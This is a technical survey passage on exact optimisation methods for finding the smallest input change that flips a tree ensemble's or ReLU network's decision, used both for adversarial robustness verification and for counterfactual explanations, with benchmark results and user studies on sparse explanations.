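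The result holds for any distance, and for explanations as well as attacks. But it concerns the worst case, and the problem may be much easier for ensembles trained on real data. Vidal and Ferry add that mixed-integer solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware combined.

### Digits and hardened trees

In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues tested their encoding on models that classify handwritten digits as 2 or 6. They trained seven models: boosted trees, a random forest, two linear models, an ensemble of linear classifiers, a neural network and a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel. The two linear models misclassified 1.5% of the test images, and the other five misclassified at most 0.25%. They then took 100 test images that all seven models classified correctly and looked for the smallest change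 to each image that would flip each model's decision.

The two tree ensembles were the easiest to evade under all four distances, and under L1 and L2 the changes were negligible. The support vector machine seemed the hardest, but the solver found proven minima for only five of the models. For the neural network and the support vector machine, the researchers used gradient and greedy searches, which give only an upper limit on the smallest change, so these two may be easier to evade than they appeared. The minima for the tree ensembles, the linear models and the ensemble of linear classifiers are exact, so they can be compared directly. The tree ensembles were easier to evade than the linear models even though they made far fewer errors, so high accuracy doesn't protect a model from evasion.

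The researchers then tried to harden the boosted trees. Before training each new tree, they changed up to 28 of the 784 pixels in every training image to mislead the current ensemble as much as possible, and added the altered images to the training data with their true labels. Over 1,000 rounds, this produced more than 11 million altered images. The exact solver would have been far too slow for this, so they used a greedy method that repeatedly changes the single pixel that moves the score most.

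The hardened model was slightly more accurate than the original boosted trees (0.20% errors instead of 0.25%). Under L0 it looked harder to evade than any of the other seven models, but under L1, L2 and L∞ it was easier to evade than the original. The L0 result is less certain. The solver had not finished on the hardened model after a day, so the published distances are those of the best attacks it found within an hour. A large L0 distance may only mean that the solver had not yet found a better attack, whereas an attack that needs less change than the original model's proven minimum is conclusive evidence of a weakness.

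### The same problem, posed for explanations

Kantchelian and colleagues knew of only one earlier paper on evading tree ensembles, which used a genetic algorithm to disguise malicious PDF files. But Cui, Chen and colleagues had written the minimal-perturbation problem for these models as an integer linear programme a year before them, in *Optimal action extraction for random forests and boosted trees* (2015). Their work was meant for doctors and businesses who want to know the cheapest action that would lead to a more favourable prediction. Like Kantchelian and colleagues, they proved the problem NP-hard.

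Cui and colleagues' encoding uses a 0-1 variable for every interval of every feature and another for every leaf. OCEAN, the program in Parmentier and Vidal's *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (2021), uses far fewer 0-1 variables. It treats the input as one unit of flow that enters each tree at the top and divides between the two branches at every test. Each level of each tree has a 0-1 variable λ, which sends all the flow on that level left when it is 1 and right when it is 0.

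At the first test, only one of the two branches is open, so the whole unit of flow goes down it. The same happens at the single test it reaches on each later level. Parmentier and Vidal used this argument to prove that the whole unit ends in one leaf, even though the flow variables are continuous. In the example tree, where inputs that pass a test go left, λ = 1 on the first level and λ = 0 on the second lead to leaf 2. One variable per level is enough because an input meets only one test on each level, so a tree with 32 leaves needs 5 such variables.

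The paths in different trees must also be consistent with each other, so OCEAN has a continuous variable for each tested value of a feature. These variables are ordered, like the pᵢ in Kantchelian and colleagues' encoding. However, the solver now branches on the route through each tree, and the feature values follow from that, whereas in the earlier encoding it branches on the tests and the leaves follow.

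Parmentier and Vidal proved that their relaxation is at least as tight as that of Cui and colleagues. Their formulation, OCEAN, is also much smaller. For 100 trees of depth 5 trained on US census data, its constraints contained 18,330 non-zero coefficients, compared with 163,605 in Cui and colleagues' formulation. At depth 8, the counts were 127,755 and 3.2 million.

On eight datasets, with 100 trees of depth 5, OCEAN took between 0.5 and 3 seconds on average to find and certify the nearest counterfactual under L1. Cui and colleagues' encoding, which Parmentier and Vidal reprogrammed for the comparison, was slightly faster on the dataset with the fewest features, but it took up to 70 seconds on others and exceeded the 15-minute limit on two. The difference grew with the size of the forest. With 500 trees on a student dataset, OCEAN finished within two minutes, while the other exact methods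 had not finished after five hours.

### Logic and constraint programming

Mixed-integer optimisation is one of several exact methods for this problem. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) introduced MACE, which writes the model as a logical formula. For a tree, the formula lists the tests on the path to each leaf and the resulting class. A second formula requires the changed input to be within distance δ of the original. A satisfiability solver checks whether any input satisfies both formulas, and MACE repeatedly halves the search range for δ until it is smaller than a chosen tolerance.

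MACE also works for logistic regression and neural networks, and it accepts weighted mixtures of L0, L1 and L∞. A mixture would break the tie in the example, where both changes alter one feature but raising x₀ to 1 has the smaller L1 distance.

The result is only as exact as the tolerance, which matters when the minimum is tiny. In one of Parmentier and Vidal's tests, on credit-card data with trees of depth 3, MACE with a tolerance of 0.001 gave answers about six times as far away as the true minima. In Karimi and colleagues' tests on their own credit data, MACE's counterfactuals for a random forest under L1 were on average 61% closer than the nearest training example with the wanted class, and 97% closer with a tighter tolerance of 0.00001.

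A second logical method uses maximum satisfiability, or MaxSAT. The solver must satisfy all hard clauses but may break soft clauses for a penalty. Alesya Raevskaya and Tuomo Lehtonen applied it to random forests in 2025. The hard clauses describe the trees and the desired class, and the soft clauses say that each feature stays on its current side of each tested value. In the example, x₀ starts at 0, and the clauses "stay below 1" and "stay below 2" each have a penalty of 1. Moving to 1 breaks the first clause, and moving to 2 breaks both, so the total penalty equals the L1 distance.

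*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) added an encoding for constraint programming. In constraint programming, each variable has a list of possible values, and the solver keeps removing those that cannot be part of a solution. The encoding replaces the value of a numerical feature with the number of the interval it falls in. For x₀ in the example, the possible values are 0 (below 1), 1 (from 1 to 2) and 2 (above 2), and a table lists how much each adds to the total change. Leaves 1 and 3 score too low, so the solver can remove them. Leaves 2 and 4 both require x₀ to be at least 1, so it can also remove interval 0. The constraints can be logical rules, such as "if the input ends in leaf 2, x₀ is in interval 1", and don't have to be rewritten as linear inequalities.

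Khouna and colleagues compared this encoding with OCEAN, MACE and MaxSAT on ten datasets, usually with 100 trees of depth 5 and a limit of 15 minutes per search. The fastest method depended on how the trees vote. MaxSAT was fastest for random forests in which each tree votes for one class and the class with the most votes wins, since counting votes is easy to express in logic. Constraint programming was fastest for boosted trees and for forests in which each tree contributes a numerical score, where MaxSAT needs very large formulas to add up the scores. MACE came first in only one of 3,380 comparisons.

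The table gives the median time under L1 for random forests that add up numerical scores. Numerical features here are only the continuous ones, not those with a limited number of ordered levels.

| Dataset | Features | Numerical | Constraint programming (s) | OCEAN (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 57 | 57 | 11.6 | 61.9 |
| Online news | 47 | 37 | 6.3 | 41.9 |
| Seeds | 7 | 7 | 1.6 | 20.2 |
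| Credit cards | 14 | 0 | 3.1 | 15.7 |
| German credit | 9 | 1 | 3.4 | 13.9 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 5 | 0 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Census income | 11 | 2 | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 0 | 1.9 | 7.2 |
| Phishing | 30 | 0 | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| Students | 30 | 0 | 1.4 | 5.8 |

The number of features alone is a poor guide to how hard the search will be. OCEAN was slowest on the three datasets with the most numerical features, one of which has only seven features in total. Almost every tree can test a numerical feature against a different value, while a yes-or-no feature has only one value to test.

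OCEAN's times are longer than those reported in 2021 partly because they include the time to build the optimisation problem. Without the building time, OCEAN and constraint programming were about equally fast, so a bank that builds the problem once and reuses it for many applicants would gain little by switching to constraint programming. Constraint programming did find good solutions earlier, which helps if the search has to stop before it finishes. Its lead was largest under L2 on data with many numerical features, because OCEAN's objective becomes quadratic under L2. Kantchelian and colleagues' encoding would have stayed linear, but the comparison did not include it, so its speed relative to the newer methods is unknown.

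### Calculating the answers in advance

All of these methods start a new search for each input. But the ensemble stays the same, so *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) does most of the computation in advance. An ensemble divides the space of inputs into boxes, and all inputs in a box get the same class. The example tree has four boxes, one for each leaf. The nearest counterfactual is the closest point of the closest box with the wanted class. The closest point of a given box is easy to find, because any feature outside the box's range moves to the nearer end of that range and the others stay as they are.

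The preparation step extracts a compact list of boxes from the ensemble and sorts them into a hierarchy, with a larger box around each group. For a new input, the search starts with the group whose surrounding box is closest. No box in a group can be closer than its surrounding box, so the distance to the surrounding box is a lower bound for the group. The search stops with a certified answer once the best box found so far is at least as close as every remaining bound. This is again branch and bound, but the lower bounds come from distances to boxes instead of relaxations.

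On five datasets, with 100 trees of depth 5, Khouna and colleagues' method took 1.4 to 45 milliseconds per counterfactual, while OCEAN took 0.6 to 43 seconds. Preparing the map took less than a second on two of the datasets and two to nine minutes on the other three. On breast cancer data, this preparation saves time only after about 500 explanations, because OCEAN takes little more than a second for each. On diabetes data, where OCEAN takes 43 seconds, it saves time after 11.

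The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the depth of the ensemble, and extracting them is the slowest part of the preparation. None of the five datasets had more than 23 features. The map has to be rebuilt whenever the bank retrains its model, but it can be reused for people who differ in how hard they find it to change each feature.

### How far heuristics overshoot

Exact solutions can be used to measure how good faster, approximate methods are. Feature Tweaking, a well-known example for trees, takes a path in one tree that leads to the wanted class, changes the input just enough to follow it, and checks whether the whole ensemble now returns that class. Because it derives each change from a single tree, it can miss changes that work only by altering several trees' predictions together.

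In Parmentier and Vidal's comparison, Feature Tweaking found no counterfactuals on two of the eight datasets. On the other six, its counterfactuals were between 1.4 and 31.7 times as far away as the optimal ones, and it was slower than OCEAN.

The experiments with counterfactual maps included two other heuristics, DiCE and LIRE. DiCE samples possible changes at random and is meant to produce a varied set of counterfactuals. LIRE searches only the boxes that contain training data.

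| Method | Distance relative to the optimum | Searches without a result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature Tweaking | 1.0 to 3.2 times | 41% to 93% |
| DiCE | 1.0 to 4.8 times | 1% to 17% |
| LIRE | 1.1 to 3.4 times | none |

The distances cover only successful searches, which makes Feature Tweaking look better than it is. LIRE was about as fast as the maps once the maps were ready. Some of LIRE's extra distance may also be deliberate, since a larger change can be worthwhile if the resulting input resembles the training data. On the COMPAS data, all three heuristics came within about 10% of the optimum when they succeeded, so their error depends heavily on the dataset.

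An applicant who receives a counterfactual three times as far away as necessary may give up on a loan she could have obtained. Khouna and colleagues point out that such errors can also be unequal, so that one applicant gets a nearly minimal change while another, equally close to approval, gets a much larger one. The same errors make a model look safer than it is to someone testing it against attacks, and a failed search is especially misleading. Feature Tweaking found no way to change the decision in 93% of its searches on the breast cancer data, although the exact methods found one every time.

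## How does a solver find the smallest change for a neural network?

A ReLU network passes an input through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and adds a constant. If the result is positive, the unit is on and outputs it; otherwise the unit is off and outputs zero. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network's score is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the smallest change is as easy to find as for a linear classifier. The problem is hard because the number of on-off patterns can double with every unit. Twenty units can have about a million patterns, and a hundred can have more than 10³⁰.

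### One unit as linear constraints

Let s be a unit's weighted sum, including the constant, and y its output. Let l and u be two numbers that s can never go below or above. Tjeng and colleagues describe the unit with a 0-1 variable a and four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ ua, y ≤ s − l(1 − a).

If a is 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ s. Together with y ≥ s, this gives y = s, and y ≥ 0 rules out a negative sum. The third constraint becomes y ≤ u, which always holds. If a is 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ s rules out a positive sum. The last constraint becomes y ≤ s − l, which always holds because s is at least l. The third and last constraints are therefore big-M constraints, with u and −l as the large constants. The tree encodings of Kantchelian and colleagues did not need such constants.

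Suppose a unit has the sum s = 2x₁ − x₂, and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The sum is lowest at (0, 1) and highest at (1, 0), so l = −1 and u = 2. When s is 0, the true output is 0. But the relaxation lets a be a fraction, so y can be as large as the smaller of 2a and 1 − a. Setting a to 1/3 allows an output of 2/3. The looser bounds l = −10 and u = 20 are also correct, but with the same a they allow an output of 6.67, more than three times the unit's true maximum of 2.

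Suppose that this unit is the whole network, that it approves an applicant when y is at least 0.5, and that the original input is (0, 1). Under L1, the smallest change raises x₁ by 0.75, which takes s from −1 to 0.5. In the relaxation with bounds −1 and 2, the highest output for a given s is 2(s + 1)/3, so s only has to reach −0.25. Raising x₁ by 0.375 is enough, so the lower bound is half the true distance. With the looser bounds, the relaxation allows an output of at least 0.5 at the original input, so the lower bound is zero.

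With one unit, the solver needs only two branches in either case. Approval is impossible when the unit is off and requires a change of 0.75 when it is on. In a larger network, a solver with a lower bound near zero can't close a branch until it has fixed many units, and each unit it fixes can double the number of branches. Loose bounds also get looser from layer to layer, because one layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.

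Tight bounds can make the 0-1 variable unnecessary. If the search covers only inputs within an L∞ distance of 0.2 from (0, 1), x₁ is at most 0.2 and x₂ at least 0.8, so s lies between −1 and −0.4. The unit is always off in this region, so the solver can replace it with y = 0. If l were zero or more, the unit would always be on, and the solver could replace it with y = s. Only units that can be on or off in the region, which Tjeng and colleagues call unstable, need a 0-1 variable.

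### Calculating the bounds

Interval arithmetic is the way to get l and u that takes the least computation. It sets each input to whichever end of its range makes the sum lowest or highest. In later layers, this can combine values that never occur together. Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, give an example with two inputs between −1 and 2. One sum is x₁ + x₂, which lies between −2 and 4, and another is −x₁ − x₂, between −4 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives a range of −6 to 6 for their total, although it is always 0.

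Linear programming, which optimises a linear objective under linear constraints, accounts for both sums at once and finds the correct answer. It is slower because it requires one optimisation for each unit's lower bound and another for its upper bound. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with interval arithmetic and use linear programming only for units that interval arithmetic cannot show to be always on or always off.

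### From a cart and pole to images

Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) made one of the first uses of such an encoding in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*. They asked whether a network can ever produce a particular output from a given range of inputs. They tested a controller with 48 hidden units that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. For one range of states in which the pole leans four to five degrees to the right, they proved that the controller always scores a push to the right well above a push to the left. An attack is a special case of their question, in which the inputs lie close to x and the output is a wrong class. They used the same large constant M for every unit, and their method could handle more than 500 units.

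Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, looked for the smallest attacks on digit classifiers under L1. They required the classifier to misread each digit as the one five places further on, such as a 0 as a 5, with a score at least 20% higher than that of any other digit. Changing two or three pixels was often enough. When they limited the change in each pixel to 0.2, more pixels had to change.

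They gave each unit its own constants and compared the solver's automatic bounds with tighter ones, which they computed layer by layer by solving two small mixed-integer problems for each unit. The table gives averages over 100 runs per network. Each run had a limit of 300 seconds, and unfinished runs count as 300 seconds.

| Hidden units | Solved, automatic bounds | Time (s) | Solved, tightened bounds | Time (s) |
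|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100% | 1.0 | 100% | 0.6 |
| 48 | 97% | 48.2 | 100% | 7.5 |
| 46 | 64% | 158.5 | 100% | 12.1 |
| 54 | 24% | 263.0 | 98% | 43.9 |
| 70 | 7% | 290.9 | 67% | 171.1 |

The times exclude calculating the tighter bounds, which could take up to five minutes per bound. But the same bounds work for every image, so this extra time matters less when there are many images to attack. Even with the tighter bounds, the solver took an hour or more on a network with 186 hidden units.

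Tjeng and colleagues got much further by calculating new bounds for each image, using only the region within the attacker's budget. On a digit classifier with 4,804 units and an L∞ budget of 0.1, their method took 3.5 seconds per image on average. When they calculated the bounds for all possible images instead, the average rose to 58 seconds. When they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, the average was 4,598 seconds, most of it spent calculating the bounds.

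The total number of units predicted solving time poorly. The table shows five of their digit classifiers at the same budget. Three were trained to minimise a provable upper limit on the damage an attack can do. The other two had adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data.

| Training | Units | Unstable units per image | Time per image (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable limit, from linear programming | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |
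| Provable limit, from linear programming | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| Adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
| Adversarial | 400 | 55 | 3.7 |
| Provable limit, from semidefinite programming | 500 | 298 | 312 |

The second and third networks have the same architecture, yet the solver takes almost 40 times as long on one as on the other. The last network has about a hundredth as many units as the first but takes nearly seven times as long. It has almost as many unstable units as the first, and the solver could not rule out any of the wrong digits in advance, whereas for the first network it could rule out almost seven on average.

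The largest network they verified had 107,496 units and classified small colour photographs. The solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images. However, this network misclassified 73% of the photographs before any attack, so the result does not show that exact search works on accurate networks of that size.

### Nearest counterfactuals

Mohammadi and colleagues used Tjeng and colleagues' encoding to explain decisions about people. MACE, the earlier exact method based on a satisfiability solver, sometimes failed to finish on networks with only 20 units. But the distance to the nearest counterfactual isn't known in advance, so the solver can't start with bounds for a small region, as it can with a fixed budget.

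Mohammadi and colleagues tried two approaches to this problem. One uses bounds for the whole input space and minimises the distance directly. The other starts by searching within a very small distance of the original input and doubles that limit until it finds a counterfactual. It then repeatedly halves the remaining range of distances to locate the nearest one. It calculates new bounds for each range, so the early searches are easy. In the one-unit example, the unit is always off within L1 distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 from the original input, so the solver can reject all three without branching. At a limit of 0.8, s can reach 0.6, so a counterfactual exists. At 0.6, s can reach only 0.2, which is too low, and further steps converge on 0.75.

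They tested both versions on data about income, credit and reoffending (COMPAS), using 500 people per setting and two-layer networks with ten units per layer. The counterfactuals were about as close as those from MACE, the exact reference, and took much less time to compute. The mixed-integer versions also produced counterfactuals under L2 on the income and credit data, where MACE produced none.

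They compared the direct version with DiCE, which uses gradients when the model is a neural network. DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original inputs and took considerably longer to compute. DiCE also failed to find one for two of the 500 people in the income data, while the exact method found one for everyone. However, DiCE ran with its default settings, so tuning might have narrowed the difference.

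On larger networks for the income and credit data, DiCE became faster than the exact methods, although its counterfactuals remained much further from the original inputs. The exact methods can also fail in practice because rounding errors build up as values pass through many layers. On COMPAS data, with networks of increasing depth, the direct version found a counterfactual in 99.1% of cases on average, the version with the growing range in 93.7%, and DiCE in 96.4%. Rounding errors also sometimes increased the distances. The version with the growing range gave more stable distances, and Mohammadi and colleagues suggest using each version to check the other.

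The same program can return several counterfactuals. After finding one, it adds a constraint that the next must be at least a chosen distance from the one just found, then minimises the distance to the original input again. In a test on COMPAS data, a set of six counterfactuals found this way was about as varied as DiCE's but much closer to the original input. Each further counterfactual takes longer to find because the program has one more constraint.

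### Tighter constraints for a single unit

The four constraints are the tightest possible linear description of a unit if the solver knows only that s lies between l and u. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a tighter description exists when s is a weighted sum of inputs that have their own limits. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) provides this tighter description for a single unit.

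For the unit with s = 2x₁ − x₂, one additional constraint is y ≤ 2x₁, which is valid because x₂ is never negative and so can only lower s. At the input (0, 0) it forces y to be 0, where the earlier relaxation allowed 2/3. The other is y ≤ 1 − x₂ + a. When the unit is on, this becomes y ≤ 2 − x₂, which holds because 2x₁ is at most 2. When the unit is off, it becomes y ≤ 1 − x₂, which holds because y is 0. With both constraints, the lower bound on the distance from (0, 1) to approval rises from 0.375 to 0.5, while the true minimum is still 0.75.

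There is one such constraint for every subset of the inputs. Two inputs give four constraints, including the two big-M constraints, but the 784 pixels of a digit image give about 10²³⁶. That is too many to list, so a solver can instead solve the problem without them, find the one that the current solution violates most, add it, and solve again. Finding that constraint takes a single pass through the inputs.

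The stronger formulation can still be slower. A mixed-integer solver solves a linear programme in every branch, and each added constraint makes these programmes larger. The stronger formulation saves time only if it lets the solver discard enough branches. Its constraints are the tightest possible only for each unit considered alone, so the relaxation of the whole network can remain loose. And if bounds for a small region have already fixed most units as on or off, the formulation can tighten only the few that remain.

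### Bound propagation

The strongest current tools avoid solving most of these linear programmes. The leading one, alpha-beta-CROWN, combines branch and bound with bound propagation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes this tool and its rivals.

Bound propagation replaces each unstable unit with two straight lines, one above its output and one below. In the example, the upper line is y ≤ 2(s + 1)/3. Substituting 2x₁ − x₂ for s gives

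y ≤ (4x₁ − 2x₂ + 2)/3.

Over a range of inputs, the right-hand side is largest when x₁ is at its upper limit and x₂ is at its lower limit, because x₁ has a positive coefficient and x₂ a negative one. In a deep network, the tool repeats the substitution from the last layer back to the inputs. Terms can cancel along the way, so the tool would find that x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂ add up to 0, which interval arithmetic misses.

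The lower line y ≥ αs is valid for any α between 0 and 1, and the tool adjusts α by gradient steps to get the best bound. If the bound is still too loose, the tool splits an unstable unit into an on branch and an off branch and calculates new bounds for each. A graphics processor can work on many branches at once. For smaller networks, alpha-beta-CROWN also uses the mixed-integer formulation of Tjeng and colleagues, with bounds from its own propagation.

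### How large a network can exact methods handle?

In the annual competition, each tool has a limited time to find an input in a given range that makes a network violate a stated condition, such as keeping the correct class, or to prove that no such input exists. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alpha-beta-CROWN came first in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. It won again in 2026, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108.

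The table gives alpha-beta-CROWN's results in 2026 on six of the 24 test sets in the main track.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Photographs, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
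| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Photographs, VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Some of the problems on VGG-16, a well-known image network, let only a single pixel change, and such a small region leaves few unstable units. Solving all the VGG-16 problems is therefore less impressive than the network's size suggests. The sets with 100 and 200 classes are harder than a random sample of images, because their designers removed cases that a basic form of bound propagation could prove.

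A larger test gives a better idea of how hard typical cases are. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method meant to make them provably robust, then ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The program left 5% of the 60,000 cases undecided overall, and 14% for one network that classified 85% of unaltered photographs correctly.

The transformers had only two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification possible. The transformers classified about 60% of the photographs correctly. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But the designers had removed nearly all cases with known adversarial examples, and they warn that this test set may not expose false proofs. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other problems in the main track.

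Current methods can find the exact smallest input change for a small network that assesses loan applications from a few dozen features. The language models that people use every day are transformers with billions of parameters, which makes them far too large for exact search.

### From yes or no to the nearest input

Verifying a network within a fixed budget isn't enough to explain its decision. If no input within the budget changes the decision, a rejected applicant learns that small changes won't help, but not what would. If the verifier finds an input that does change the decision, it stops, even though a much closer one may exist. In the one-unit example with an L1 budget of 2, it could return (1, 0), which reverses both features, when raising x₁ by 0.75 is enough.

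The halving search over budgets described earlier finds the missing distance, and its last successful call returns the input. Each successful call also lowers the upper limit to the distance of the input it found, which may be well below the budget. If a call runs out of time, the search still gives a range for the minimum.

The later calls use budgets close to the true minimum, where quick methods are least reliable. Tjeng and colleagues found that a strong gradient attack was far more likely to miss an adversarial example when the smallest one was only just within the budget. On their digit classifier with a budget of 0.4, the error rate under attack was 39% when measured with the gradient attack and 49% with exact search.

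A verifier built for images usually searches a box, in which each feature can take any value within its range. An L∞ budget has this shape, but an L1 budget does not, and a box also contains fractional values for yes-or-no features. Mohammadi and colleagues avoid both problems by giving the mixed-integer solver the distance and the whole-number restrictions directly. With a pure network verifier, extra units can enforce the whole-number restriction. For a feature x between 0 and 1, the expression x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero only when x is 0 or 1, so the verifier can require it to be zero. One of the competition's test sets uses extra units this way to turn logical formulas with up to 100 true-or-false variables into ReLU networks. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 100 problems in the set.

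Rounding causes particular trouble for nearest inputs because they lie on the decision boundary, where two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can disagree about the class. In 2026, the competition's organisers gave full points to counterexamples whose outputs missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, but did not let them overturn another tool's proof. A bank could avoid the problem by requiring a score slightly above its threshold, though this would make the change slightly larger.

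The proofs depend on the software being correct. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and alpha-beta-CROWN gave one such answer. Anyone can check a counterfactual by running the model on it, but to know that no closer one exists, they have to trust the solver or repeat the search. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want to require tools to produce proofs of such negative answers.

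## Why should an explanation change few features?

A solver can minimise any of the usual distances, so the user has to choose one. An attack on an image can alter every pixel slightly and still succeed, but most researchers who generate explanations want to change as few features as possible. They call this sparsity and measure it by the number of features changed, the L0 count. The method in *FCx* (2026), for instance, minimises this count to make its counterfactuals easier to interpret.

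There are three arguments for sparsity: a short explanation is easier to understand, each change takes effort to make, and a short list isolates what the decision depended on. User studies support these arguments less than their popularity suggests.

### Taking in the explanation

Wachter and colleagues argued that people find a counterfactual easier to understand if most variables stay constant. Computer scientists usually attribute this to limited working memory, but Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, think the way people learn categories explains it better. When people learn to sort unfamiliar items, they prefer items that differ in a single feature, unless they know that some features depend on others. Keane and Smyth therefore called a counterfactual "good" if it changed one or two features. They added that nobody had specifically tested this argument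 on explanations of AI decisions.

Later tests gave mixed results. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), Liedeker, Ell and colleagues had 167 people each rate 12 of 85 counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. The ratings covered accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. Across all 85 counterfactuals, the number of changed features had almost no correlation with the average rating (between −0.1 and 0.1).

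The results differed between the three subjects. For mushrooms, several measures, including the number of changes, correlated negatively with the ratings for detail and satisfaction (−0.38 to −0.64). Liedeker and colleagues read this as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. They found a preference for more comprehensive counterfactuals for obesity, and no significant correlation for heart disease. But their published rating scale runs from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no". Unless they reversed it before the analysis, both preferences would be the opposite of those reported. The near-zero overall correlation does not depend on the direction of the scale. With only 25 or 30 counterfactuals per subject, the study could reliably detect only large effects within each subject.

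*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski et al., 2025) analysed ratings by 206 people. Complexity seemed to be independent of satisfaction, so people were not necessarily less satisfied with a more detailed explanation. According to *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Festor et al., 2026), experiments that compare different types of explanation are largely nonexistent. The little evidence available does not support a general limit of one or two changes.

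### The effort of each change

Verma and colleagues imagine an applicant, Alice, who would find it easier to work on her income alone than to change many things at once. This is plausible, but it justifies counting the changes only if each would take her about the same effort.

*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports interviews with 43 people, in two sessions, about how they choose between counterfactuals as courses of action. An earlier pilot study had found that the standard measures often disagreed with people's preferences. The paper's model predicted with 84% accuracy which counterfactual a person would prefer, and it matched preferences 34% better than measures such as distance. People's choices therefore follow a pattern that distance only partly captures. However, participants only had to choose an option, not carry it out, so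 the interviews show how much effort people expect a change to take, which may differ from the effort it really takes.

### What the decision depended on

Keane and Smyth illustrate the third argument with an app that predicts whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. The table gives the original case and two counterfactuals.

| Feature | Original case | One change | Four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
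| Weight | 80 kg | 80 kg | 80 kg |
| Time spent drinking | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Sex | male | male | female |
| Stomach | empty | empty | full |
| Units of alcohol | 6 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Prediction | over the limit | under | under |

The first counterfactual shows that an extra half-hour would have been enough. The second doesn't show which of its four differences mattered, and one of them, the larger amount of alcohol, would raise the level by itself. Minimising the number of changed features removes such unnecessary changes. If the minimum is two, no change to a single feature would have worked.

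Wachter and colleagues point out that a short list of changes does not show that the other features were irrelevant. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, describes a model that predicts law students' grades. For one student with an above-average prediction, the nearest counterfactual lowers his entrance exam score from 39.0 to 33.9. Someone who saw only this counterfactual would not learn that the model would also have predicted below-average grades if the student had been Black. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, say that the changes a person could make do not reflect the main reasons for a prediction.

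Two user studies are relevant to this argument. In *Evaluating Explainable Artifical Intelligence*, Förster, Klier and colleagues (2020) asked 164 people to assess explanations and found that concreteness, coherence and relevance were decisive. In *Capturing Users’ Reality*, Förster, Hühn and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of explaining a neural network's estimates of house prices. One looked only for small, sparse changes and changed a median of three features. The other also favoured houses resembling those in the data and changed a median of six.

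The researchers showed pairs of houses to 46 students and asked whether the houses differed exactly in the features that explained the difference in price. The counterfactuals with more changes got the higher rating in 63% of comparisons, even though the students more often agreed that those houses differed in too many features. Both results were only weakly significant (p < 0.1). The students also found the houses with more changes more realistic (1.78 against 1.50 on a scale from 0 to 3), a clearer difference (p < 0.01). The experiment suggests that people will accept a longer list of changes if the result makes sense to them, but it doesn't show that they like long lists, because the two methods differed in realism as well as length.

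### Why L1 tends to change few features

Wachter and colleagues encourage sparsity through the rescaled L1 distance introduced earlier, which uses each feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |x′ₖ − xₖ| / MADₖ.

Suppose five applicants earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £200,000. The median is £30,000, and the incomes differ from it by £10,000, £5,000, £0, £10,000 and £170,000. The median of these differences (the MAD) is £10,000, so raising an income by £10,000 adds 1 to the distance. The standard deviation is about £69,000, mostly because of the applicant who earns £200,000. If she earned £50,000 instead, the MAD would still be £10,000.

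The formula fails for most yes-or-no features. If more than half of the people share a value, that value is the median, and the MAD is zero. Russell therefore uses a rescaled standard deviation for these features, so a switch counts as a larger change when one value is rare. If 6% of people have one of the two values, a switch is 4.2 standard deviations, compared with 2 if people are split evenly.

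L1 tends to give sparse answers because shifting some of the change to a more effective feature reduces the total change needed, as in the earlier linear example. The law student described earlier was typical of the five whom Wachter and colleagues tested. Scaled L2 changed the grade average of all five, while scaled L1 changed only the exam score and, for the two Black students, race.

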